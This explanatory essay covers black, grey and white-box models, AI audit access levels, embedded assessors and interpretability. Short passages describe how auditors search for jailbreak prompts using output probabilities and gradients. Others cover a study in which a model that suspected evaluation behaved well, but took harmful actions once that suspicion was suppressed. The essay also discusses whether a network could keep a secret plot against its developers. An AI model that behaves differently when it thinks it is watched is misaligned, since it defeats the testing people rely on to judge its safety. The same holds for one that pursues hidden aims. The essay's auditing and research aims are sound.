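# Grey-box and black-box models: what it means to inspect a system's internals while it runs

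## What a black box is, and what there is to see inside a neural network

A black box is a system that people judge only by its inputs and outputs, either because they can't inspect its internals or because nobody understands them. A white box is a system whose internals are fully open to inspection, and a grey box is somewhere between the two. Engineers first used the terms for electrical equipment in the middle of the twentieth century, and software testers later adopted them. Today the terms are common in arguments about artificial intelligence, where the box is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training.

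*Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, picks the thermostat as the clearest example of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A thermostat takes regular readings of a room's temperature and switches the heating or cooling to keep the room at the temperature someone has set. If the room gets too cold, a technician can follow the circuit diagram from the sensor to the switch and find the part that failed. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is stored as a file of numbers. A model with 70 billion numbers, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. The technician can read any number in the file, but the numbers have no labels, and no diagram comes with the file to connect any of them to a wrong answer the model gave.

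Both objects are systems, meaning sets of parts that someone chooses to treat as one thing. The input is whatever acts on the system from outside, and the output is whatever the system does that an observer can record. The internal state is everything inside the system that, together with the next input, determines what happens next. Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C. At 19 °C the heater is running if the room is warming up from 18 and idle if it is cooling down from 20. The input is the same in both cases, but the internal state, here the position of a switch under the cover, is different.

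### Where the term came from

The name "black box" probably became popular through wartime radar work at MIT, where engineers housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. It refers to a problem in electrical engineering, in which an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals and has to work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltages he likes to the inputs and recording the outputs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the problem in 1956. He described a literal case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth repairing.

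Ashby's method was to keep a timed record of inputs and outputs, which he called a protocol. He argued that everything anyone can learn about a black box comes from reworking that record. This means that mechanisms with the same inputs and outputs cannot be told apart. For example, an engineer who wants a circuit to conduct only when two relays are both on can wire the contacts in series or in any number of more roundabout ways, and an observer at the terminals cannot tell which.

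Ashby also concluded that when observers say a system has memory, this partly reflects what they cannot see, and that a long enough history can sometimes substitute for looking inside. With the thermostat's cover off, a person can predict what the heater will do from the current position of the switch, without any idea of memory. A person who has to leave the cover on can predict it equally well by remembering the last few temperatures, but will insist that the thermostat has a memory.

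In a preface for the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener described a black box as apparatus that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, though we need not know anything about the structure that does it. A white box is a similar network that someone has built to a definite structural plan. Wiener explained how to make white boxes imitate a black one. The experimenter feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output, and averages the product over time. The average gives the share that each white box should have in the combined imitation. The finished assembly does what the black box does, but its internal structure may be vastly different, so even a very good match in behaviour does not establish how the black box works.

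Wiener admitted that the two terms were "of not very well determined usage", and their usage is still unsettled. The colours can now describe where a model's structure came from, who has access to its internals, or whether anyone understands them. Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, developed a mathematical way to describe systems from the outside, general enough to cover physical, biological and social systems. He called his theory superficial because it leaves out the structure of the box, and he built it partly to show the limits of such an approach.

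Leaving out the structure is often sensible, even when the inside is in plain view. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, takes the example of a city that produces pollution. To estimate the city's total carbon dioxide it is enough to know how much fuel comes in, and it makes no difference which chimney produced which plume. (It makes a good deal of difference once one chimney is faulty and somebody has to find it.)

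Programmers adopted the vocabulary for testing. Faught (2002) reviewed Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing* and found that it covers both black-box methods, such as trying values at the edge of the permitted range, and white-box methods that measure how much of the code the tests have run. The book opens with a well-known exercise about a program that takes three lengths and reports what kind of triangle they make. A black-box tester works from the specification and tries 3, 4, 5, then 3, 3, 3, then perhaps a zero, while a white-box tester reads the code and picks inputs that send the program down every branch.

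A black-box tester can catch mistakes that a white-box tester misses. Suppose the programmer forgot to check whether the three lengths can form a triangle, as 1, 2 and 9 cannot. The white-box tester may run every branch and find nothing wrong, because the missing check has no branch to run. The black-box tester, who works from the specification, has a fair chance of catching it.

In testing, the colour of the box describes how much the tester knows about a program's internals, so a program that is a white box to its developer can be a black box to a customer. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines white-box testing by "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the internal structure (*White Box Testing*) and grey-box testing by only "some knowledge" (*focused testing*).

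### One token's path through a language model

A tester can learn a lot from the source code of an ordinary program, but a neural network's source code is fairly short and mostly describes arithmetic. The interesting differences between networks are in the numbers that the arithmetic works on. *Grey-Box Techniques*, a set of notes on making opaque algorithms easier to understand, separates these numbers into parameters and activations. Parameters, which in a neural network are the weights, are set during training and usually stay the same during use. Activations are the intermediate results, which vary with each input.

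A single unit of a network shows the difference between weights and activations. For example, a unit might take two inputs, multiply the first by 3 and the second by −1, add the results, and output the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Its weights are 3 and −1. Inputs of 2 and 5 give an activation of 1. Inputs of 1 and 5 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0. A layer consists of many such units side by side, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

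A language model also has to convert text into numbers. Suppose it is continuing the text "The room was cold, so she turned up the". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up the last token, "the", in a table of weights and gets a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers. In many models, this starting vector is the same for every "the" in every text, so it does not yet contain any information about the cold room.

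The vector then passes through the layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that something of "cold" and "turned up" reaches the position of "the". The second is a block of simple units like the one above, which works on the vector at that one position. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector that was already there. If *x*₀ is the vector from the table, and *a* and *m* are the updates from attention and from the block of units, then after *L* layers the result is

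$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream is a convenient place to take readings. One way to do this is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations.

After the last layer the software converts the vector into a score *s* for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

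$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three entries, with a score of 3 for "heating", 2 for "thermostat" and 0 for "radio". The formula gives "heating" a probability of about 71%, "thermostat" about 26% and "radio" a little under 4%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds only that token to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next position. Someone who later reads "heating" on the screen therefore cannot tell whether the second most likely token had a 26% chance or a 0.1% chance.

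The weights do not change while the network runs, and the same weights can produce a sound answer in one run and an invented one in another. An engineer can see what happened in a particular run by looking at the activations. *Grey-Box Techniques* describes two experiments that illustrate this. In the first, the experimenter disturbs a weight and measures the model's overall performance. In the second, the experimenter disturbs one unit's output for a specific input and checks whether the answer changes. Both are useful, but only the second shows whether that unit mattered to that answer.

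A model produces a great many activations as it runs. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers and a running vector of 8,192 numbers. Recording the vector after each layer gives 655,360 numbers per token, or about 66 billion over a text of 100,000 tokens. That is nearly as many numbers as the model has weights, and it leaves out everything the layers computed along the way. Software normally discards most activations as soon as the calculation no longer needs them. An investigator who has the weights, the exact input and the output tokens can recompute them, with small rounding differences between machines, but only after the run is over.

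### From one answer to a long run

For an algorithm that works through time, *Grey-Box Techniques* gives a compact formula:

state′, output = *f*(parameters, state, input)

The new state and the output depend on the parameters, the old state and the latest input. In a typical language model, the parameters are the weights, and the state carried from one token to the next is effectively the text so far. (Software also stores some activations for earlier tokens to save time, but these can be computed from the text and the weights.) People can read this text more easily than the numbers used to compute the next token from it.

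Developers have made heavy use of the readable part, the chain of thought, which is text that a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the text serves as scratch paper. It is hard to determine whether the text matches the underlying computation.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. Errors can therefore compound, because a wrong figure at step 10 is part of the model's input at step 11.

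Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take as input at once, and the text of a long job will outgrow it. One remedy is compaction, in which the agent replaces the full text of its earlier work with a summary to free space. The model no longer receives whatever the summary omits, unless the agent looks it up in a file.

An agent that keeps the temperature records of an office block with twelve sensors might note early on that one sensor reports in Fahrenheit, then lose that note in a later summary. From then on, it would average eleven readings of 20 with one of 68 and report a mean of 24 °C. That is warm for an office but possible, and the mistake would not cause a crash or set off an alarm.

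Ashby's observer who can't see inside the box would need the agent's history to explain the 24. An auditor with a complete text log, including everything from before the compaction, could trace the figure back to the missing note if something prompted them to look. But the log would still omit the activations, including any sign that the odd 68 had registered inside the model when the agent computed the average. What would it take to read the activations while the agent is still working, and which errors would that help people find?

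## The three things that white, grey and black can describe

To read an agent's activations, an operator needs access to them and some idea of what the numbers represent. People use "white box" for both the access and the understanding, although a person can have either without the other. Engineers who model physical equipment also use the term to describe where the model's structure came from.

### Where the structure came from

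In system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of equipment from measurements, white, grey and black describe where a model comes from. A white-box model comes from theory. A black-box model is a general-purpose formula that an engineer fits to recorded data, without assumptions specific to the equipment. A grey-box model takes its form from theory and some of its numbers from data.

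A heated room makes a good example. Let *T* be the temperature of the room, *T*_out the temperature outside, and *Q* the power of the heater in watts. Heat leaks through the walls in proportion to the difference in temperature, and whatever heat the room gains or loses overall changes its temperature:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{R} + Q$$

*R* is the thermal resistance of the walls, the temperature difference in degrees that drives one watt of heat through them. *C* is the heat capacity of the room, the number of joules needed to warm it by one degree.

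An engineer could work out *R* from the drawings. If the room has 50 square metres of outside wall, and each square metre loses one watt per degree, the room loses 50 watts per degree, and *R* is 1/50, or 0.02. To get *C* she would have to add up the heat capacities of the air, the plaster and the furniture, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

In the grey-box method, the engineer finds *R* and *C* from measurements. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a 1,000-watt heater holds the room at a steady 20 °C. Then *dT/dt* is zero, so *R* = 20/1,000 = 0.02 °C per watt. The engineer then turns the heater off. The equation implies that the temperature decays exponentially, with a time constant of *RC*. If the room takes seven hours to fall to 10 °C, *RC* is 7/ln 2, or about 10.1 hours, so *C* is about 1.8 million joules per degree.

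A black-box modeller would skip the physics, log the temperatures and the heater's power every hour, and fit a general formula:

$$T_{next} = a\,T + b\,T_{out} + c\,Q$$

If the room follows the equation above, and the weather and the heater hold steady within each hour, fitting a long, clean record gives *a* ≈ 0.906, *b* ≈ 0.094 and *c* ≈ 0.0019, the same numbers that the physics gives for a one-hour step. The same formula can therefore be black or grey by origin, and a reader who has only the formula can't tell which.

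Theory helps most when the record is short or noisy. The physics requires *a* and *b* to add up to 1, but the fitting procedure doesn't enforce this and might produce 0.93 and 0.09. The model would then predict that an unheated room at 20 °C, with the outside air also at 20 °C, would reach 20.4 °C an hour later and keep warming.

Real rooms also contain people and let in sunshine. The engineer could add a learned correction, a small neural network *f* that estimates the missing watts:

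$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T}{R} + Q + f$$

The result is still grey by origin, but that label covers a wide range of models. If *f* depends only on the time of day and the engineer caps it at 200 watts, the physics still determines most of the prediction. If *f* has no cap and also takes *T* and *T*_out as inputs, it can override the physics. Suppose fitting gives *R* = 0.04, twice the true value. The leak term then accounts for only 25 watts per degree, and the network can learn to subtract the other 25, which comes to 500 watts when the room is 20 degrees warmer than the street. The predictions are as good as before, but an engineer who reads *R* off the model will conclude that the walls insulate twice as well as they do.

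Under a strict definition, almost every model is grey, because even a theoretical model usually needs measured constants and even a regression assumes some mathematical form. In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025) conclude that the term "grey box" is widely used but has no clear definition. They attribute some of the confusion to a shift from older definitions, based on how an engineer created a model, to newer ones, based on whether a user can follow its decisions. Large physical simulations are now hard to classify because they come from theory but are often too complex for anyone to explain their results.

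The definitions of white-box and grey-box models can overlap. Boos and colleagues allow a white-box model to have fitted parameters, as long as its structure comes from theory. They describe a grey-box model as one that combines known physics with fitted parameters. The heated-room model, with its fitted *R* and *C*, meets both descriptions.

The proposal classifies models along two axes, from simple to complex and from mostly theoretical to mostly fitted to data. Simple theoretical models, such as Hooke's law, in which the force on a spring is proportional to its stretch, are white. Complex theoretical models, such as the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves equations for all of them, are "human-grey". Simple fitted models, such as decision trees, are "data-grey", and complex fitted models, such as deep neural networks, are black.

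Having names for two kinds of grey is useful, but Boos and colleagues also treat the axis from theory to fitting as a measure of interpretability, which partly brings back the confusion they set out to remove. A small decision tree comes entirely from data, yet it is easier to follow than most finite element simulations. Their map also does not show access, so a formula as simple as Hooke's law would stay in the white corner even if its owner kept it secret.

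### Who can look inside

The triangle program from Myers's textbook shows how partial knowledge can help a software tester. A grey-box tester might know, without having seen the code, that the program stores lengths as 16-bit integers, which go up to 32,767. She tries three sides of 30,000. Two of them add up to 60,000, which is too large to store, and on many machines the sum wraps round to −5,536. A program that checks whether two sides together exceed the third may then reject a valid equilateral triangle. A tester with only the specification would have little reason to pick 30,000, and a white-box tester could run every branch with small numbers and miss the problem.

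Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied the same vocabulary to outside auditors of AI systems. They defined these levels:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also gets limited internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens, the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input) or some activations.
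- **White-box access:** the auditor can use the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor gets information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests.

The difference between the levels is easiest to see in an attack, an input designed to make the system fail. Suppose an auditor is looking for a prompt that gets a model to give forbidden instructions. With black-box access, she reads a refusal, changes a word and reads another refusal. If the interface returns probabilities, she may notice that the chance of an answer beginning with "Sure" rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and she can keep that change and build on it.

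With white-box access she can compute a gradient, which gives, for every number in the input, how much a small change would raise the chance of the answer she is looking for. Someone who could only adjust the input vectors and watch the result would need roughly one query per number, or 8,192 for one token in the model described earlier. The gradient takes a single pass backwards through the network. (Text comes in whole tokens, so she still has to search for words that move the vectors in the right direction.)

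A black-box auditor can get some of the benefits of white-box access by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. The method only finds weaknesses that the two models share.

Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for abilities a model has but does not normally show. Researchers have found that training a language model on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo its safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous request during a black-box audit might therefore comply after a little more training, which matters if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

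Casper and colleagues' main argument is that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out unless the auditor makes further assumptions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it didn't. A white-box auditor can train a probe on the activations and test whether it distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, that is better evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently, provided the probe is good enough to detect such a distinction.

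Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for source code than for the weights, which an auditor needs for the white-box attacks.

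A better objection is that auditors might leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any computation they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. This is hard to do safely. For example, if the interface returns 6 as the product of a weight and an activation, an auditor who knows the activation was 2 can work out that the weight is 3. The other option is for auditors to work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do when they visit nuclear facilities.

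White-box access to a model doesn't guarantee outside-the-box access, or vice versa. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read all its weights, but the download may contain nothing about the training data. A regulator with a full set of documents may not be able to send the model a single prompt.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

At the start of 2024, as far as anyone outside the companies knew, developers had given external auditors only black-box access and a few documents. By June 2026, access had improved somewhat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the final and "railfree" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface (METR, 2026). OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought and answered a questionnaire, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. On the scale above, this is still mostly black-box access,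 although METR had more text to read.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month and co-written by Casper, describes assessments in which evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends that these assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

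OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, so access to one could range from sending it prompts to reading every weight.

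The four agreements are quite different:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Its staff can sample outputs from the run's checkpoints and read transcripts and monitoring records.
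- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts.
- **Goodfire**, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

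Going by these descriptions, only Goodfire's task is clearly to read activations or weights. The other assessors will mostly work with outputs, transcripts and outside-the-box information.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

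Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information. But Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI turned down. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the pilot but noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, contrasted the terms with METR's own standard from October, which says evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

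The critics are right that this is not employee-level access, though it goes well beyond what METR had in June. Much of what assessors still can't see is outside the model. An assessor who could read every weight but not OpenAI's Slack messages would have white-box access to the model and still know less than an employee about how OpenAI trains and supervises it.

### Whether anyone understands it

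The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished several meanings of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can use its parameters to work through every step from an input to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

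The heated-room model does well on all of these. A person with a calculator can predict the next hour's temperature, *R* and *C* each describe something in the room, and the two measurements determine their values uniquely. A language model with 70 billion weights does badly, since a person doing one multiplication per weight, at one per second, would need about 2,200 years to produce one token. Its unlabelled weights also have no intuitive explanation, and there is no general proof that training such a network will reach the best solution or a unique one.

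A decision tree with 10,000 nodes is somewhere in between. Each node that isn't an end point tests a simple condition, such as whether an applicant's income is below 30,000, so the tree is decomposable. If the tree is well balanced, each case passes through only 12 or 13 tests, and a clerk can check a decision in a minute or two. But the tree has about 5,000 end points, and nobody can keep them all in mind to tell whether two nearly identical applicants would ever get different decisions. Lipton noted that simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

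In the same year, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguished three reasons people find algorithms opaque: deliberate secrecy by companies and institutions, the public's lack of technical literacy, and the scale and mathematical character of machine learning, which doesn't match the way people reason. Each has a different remedy. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, and a person who can't read code can learn to or hire someone who does. Neither helps much with a large neural network, because even an expert with access to every file still can't make sense of it.

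Secrecy makes a model opaque by limiting access, while scale makes it hard to comprehend even with access. Comprehension also depends on the reader's technical literacy, since the room equation is clear to an engineer but may mean nothing to the tenant. To rate comprehension separately from access, it helps to ask how well a competent specialist with full access would understand the model. Otherwise every secret model would also count as incomprehensible.

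### Five cases on all three scales

Suppose a lender's committee draws up a secret scorecard that gives 30 points for owning a home and 20 for five years in the same job, and subtracts 40 for a missed payment. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. A bright twelve-year-old could apply the scorecard, but an applicant learns only whether she got the loan.

An open-weight language model is the reverse, because anyone can read its weights but nobody can follow most of what they do. People disagree about whether readable weights are enough to make it a white box. If a company puts the same model behind an interface that returns only text and probabilities, the access changes, but the model's origin and how hard it is to understand do not. The large decision tree has the same origin and access as the open-weight model, since both were fitted to data by a general-purpose method and users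 can read both in full, but a specialist can understand much more of the tree.

| Case | Origin of the structure | Access | Comprehension by a specialist with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scorecard | White: a committee set the rules and points | Black for the applicant, white for the lender | White |
| Open-weight language model | Black: a general-purpose network fitted to text | White for anyone who downloads it, though the training data may be missing | Mostly black |
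| Language model behind an interface that returns probabilities | Black: a general-purpose network fitted to text | Grey for the customer, white for the developer | Mostly black |
| Heated-room model with fitted *R* and *C* | Grey: form from physics, numbers from measurements | White for the engineer who built it | White |
| Decision tree with 10,000 nodes | Black: a general-purpose method fitted to data | White for anyone who has the file | Grey: single decisions are easy to follow, the whole tree is not |

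## Whether a network is a white box because every number in it can be read

The dispute over whether readable weights make a network a white box intensified in late 2023, when the machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published the essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They thought many people overestimate the danger of losing control of AI, and one of their main reasons was that AIs are white boxes.

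### The argument from access

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neural network is a computer program. Its developers can read and change every weight and every activation, cheaply and as often as they like.
2. Nobody can do anything comparable to a brain. Neuroscientists can record only a small share of a living person's neurons, and they can't rewrite the connections between them at will.
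3. A system that people can read and change this freely is a white box. AIs are therefore white boxes, and brains are black boxes.

Pope and Belrose then drew a stronger conclusion, that AIs should be easier to control than people or animals. Parents and employers have to rely on black-box methods such as praise, punishment and argument, which work tolerably well. Training a neural network directly adjusts the weights that produced the behaviour. The closest thing in nature, they argued, is the brain's reward system, which strengthens or weakens connections by fairly crude rules. They even expected training to break up a secret plot against the developers, because the circuitry behind it could do more to raise the model's score if used for something else.

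The first two premises are true, at least for a developer (a customer who only gets text back can't read or change anything). The third is a definition, and most of the replies were about it. Byrnes (2023) discussed the terms "black box" and "white box" in a section of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, although he counted it among the more nitpicky parts of his reply. The critics argued that reading a number, such as one of the unlabelled weights in the 140-gigabyte file, is different from knowing what it means.

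Pope and Belrose answered that this missed their point, which was that developers can use a model's internals to optimise it. They said this had almost nothing to do with interpreting networks. Belrose added that the argument did not depend on future AIs resembling today's language models, as long as people aligned them with white-box optimisation and not just with rewards and instructions.

The two sides were mostly talking about different things. Pope and Belrose were right that developers can read every number in a network, and the critics were right that this doesn't mean they understand it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is closer to the middle, and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that neural networks are "only kind of a black box". It is more useful to ask how much control a developer gets from access alone.

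### What access is good for without comprehension

Take the unit from earlier with weights of 3 and −1. Inputs of 2 and 5 give an output of 1. Suppose the right answer for this example is 2. The squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1, and its gradient is −4 for the first weight and −10 for the second, which means that raising either weight would reduce the error. A small step in that direction, with a step size of 0.01, changes the weights to 3.04 and −0.9. The output is now

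$$3.04 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 5 = 1.58$$

That is closer to 2, and nobody had to know what the inputs or the weights stood for. A training run repeats this for billions of weights at once. Pope and Belrose's argument holds up best here, because no one could do this without access to the weights.

The same step also changed answers nobody was checking. Inputs of 2 and 6 used to give 0 and now give 0.68. If that case is not among the training examples or the tests, the developer won't find out whether the change was an improvement.

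The unit also shows why training might leave a secret plot alone. With inputs of 1 and 5, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. Tiny changes to the weights leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and the error on this example doesn't change them. Similarly, circuitry that is inactive on every training example causes no errors for training to correct. (Many developers also shrink all the weights slightly at each step, which would gradually remove unused circuitry.) People can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. Whether a network could do the same depends on how often the relevant circuitry is active in training and whether it puts the model at any disadvantage.

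Access also allows experiments. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes one that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had not taken the harmful action in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some of these by comparing the activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario with those for a sentence introducing a real one. They then pushed the activations away from these directions while the model ran.

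The model mentioned tests less often. With some of the directions, it also took harmful actions again, at rates of up to 8 or 9%, although most settings stayed between 0 and 5%. Random directions had neither effect, so the result did not come from disturbing the model in general. The researchers needed only a plausible guess about a few directions and the ability to change activations and see what happened, not a complete explanation of the network.

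### Opaque to whom, and when

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know, at *t*, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge of it. He was writing about computer simulations, in which nobody can follow every step from the equations to the result. He also defined a stronger category, essential opacity, for processes that *X* could never know in full because of the kind of being *X* is.

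Under this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The same file of weights can be opaque to an engineer with a spreadsheet and less opaque to a colleague with better software. In five years it may be less opaque to both, even if none of its numbers have changed.

*I Can See Everything*, a review in the newsletter thezvi, quotes an example from the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata. He found a neuron, one of a network's simple units, that mostly responded to the letters "pr" but also to many apparently random characters in encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". The neuron had seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture only because he couldn't read the encoding.

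Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to *X* unless *X* knows every relevant element. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 neurons, and one engineer can explain 17 of them while another can explain 700. The process is opaque to both, although the second engineer understands far more of it. For practical purposes, it is better to treat opacity as a matter of degree and to say which question the observer wants to answer. An auditor who wants to know why an agent reported a mean temperature of 24 °C can ignore how the model handles French verbs.

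### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The obvious way to make a network less opaque is to label its neurons one at a time. A researcher shows the network many inputs, collects the ones that activate a given neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. In their 2020 paper *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014. Some neurons had clear functions, such as detecting curves, but others responded to unrelated things. The most famous of those responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

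Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated jobs polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that several neurons share. (A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat.)

A network with two neurons can store three features this way. Write the activations of the two neurons as a pair of numbers, and give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart:

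- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- spoon: (−0.5, −0.87)

If an image contains several of these objects, the network adds the arrows. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the results.

| In the image | Activations | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
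| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and spoon | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative readings, the network detects a cat on its own at full strength. If a cat and a car appear together, it detects each at half strength, and when all three objects are present, their signals cancel out and it detects nothing. This effect, called interference, does little harm if the features rarely occur together, so superposition works well when most features are absent from most pictures.

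A researcher who looks at one neuron at a time will find the arrangement confusing. The first neuron has an activation of −0.5 for both a car and a spoon, so it seems to mix two unrelated things. All the information is in the combination of the two neurons.

With more features, interference can also produce false readings. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of the theory, describes two neurons that store five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might register as "apple". If the concepts are five evenly spaced arrows and "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", the reading for the absent apple is about 0.62, while the readings for the dog and the heart are only 0.19 each.

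In a large network whose activations have 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1%, so the network could store far more than 8,192 features with little interference, provided that few are active at once. If networks do this, labelling single neurons is the wrong method, and researchers first have to find the directions that represent features. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

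*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same image network. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings and revealed curve detectors that nobody had seen in individual neurons, which filled gaps in the known set. These results fit superposition well, but they don't establish that the network had packed unrelated things together arbitrarily, because a neuron with several related meanings can also be split into parts.

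### Cammarata's challenge

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay rejecting the theory he had helped to spread. He argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence and that a network's own neurons are mostly legible. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata looked again at the images for the cat-and-car neuron and asked what single thing it might detect. Within seconds he settled on a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects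 cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training from its first job to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then responded to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call this an arbitrary mixture. If a neuron's jobs are related, researchers can explain the grouping from its history and study the network directly. Otherwise, they have to untangle the network first, usually with a second model that only approximates it.

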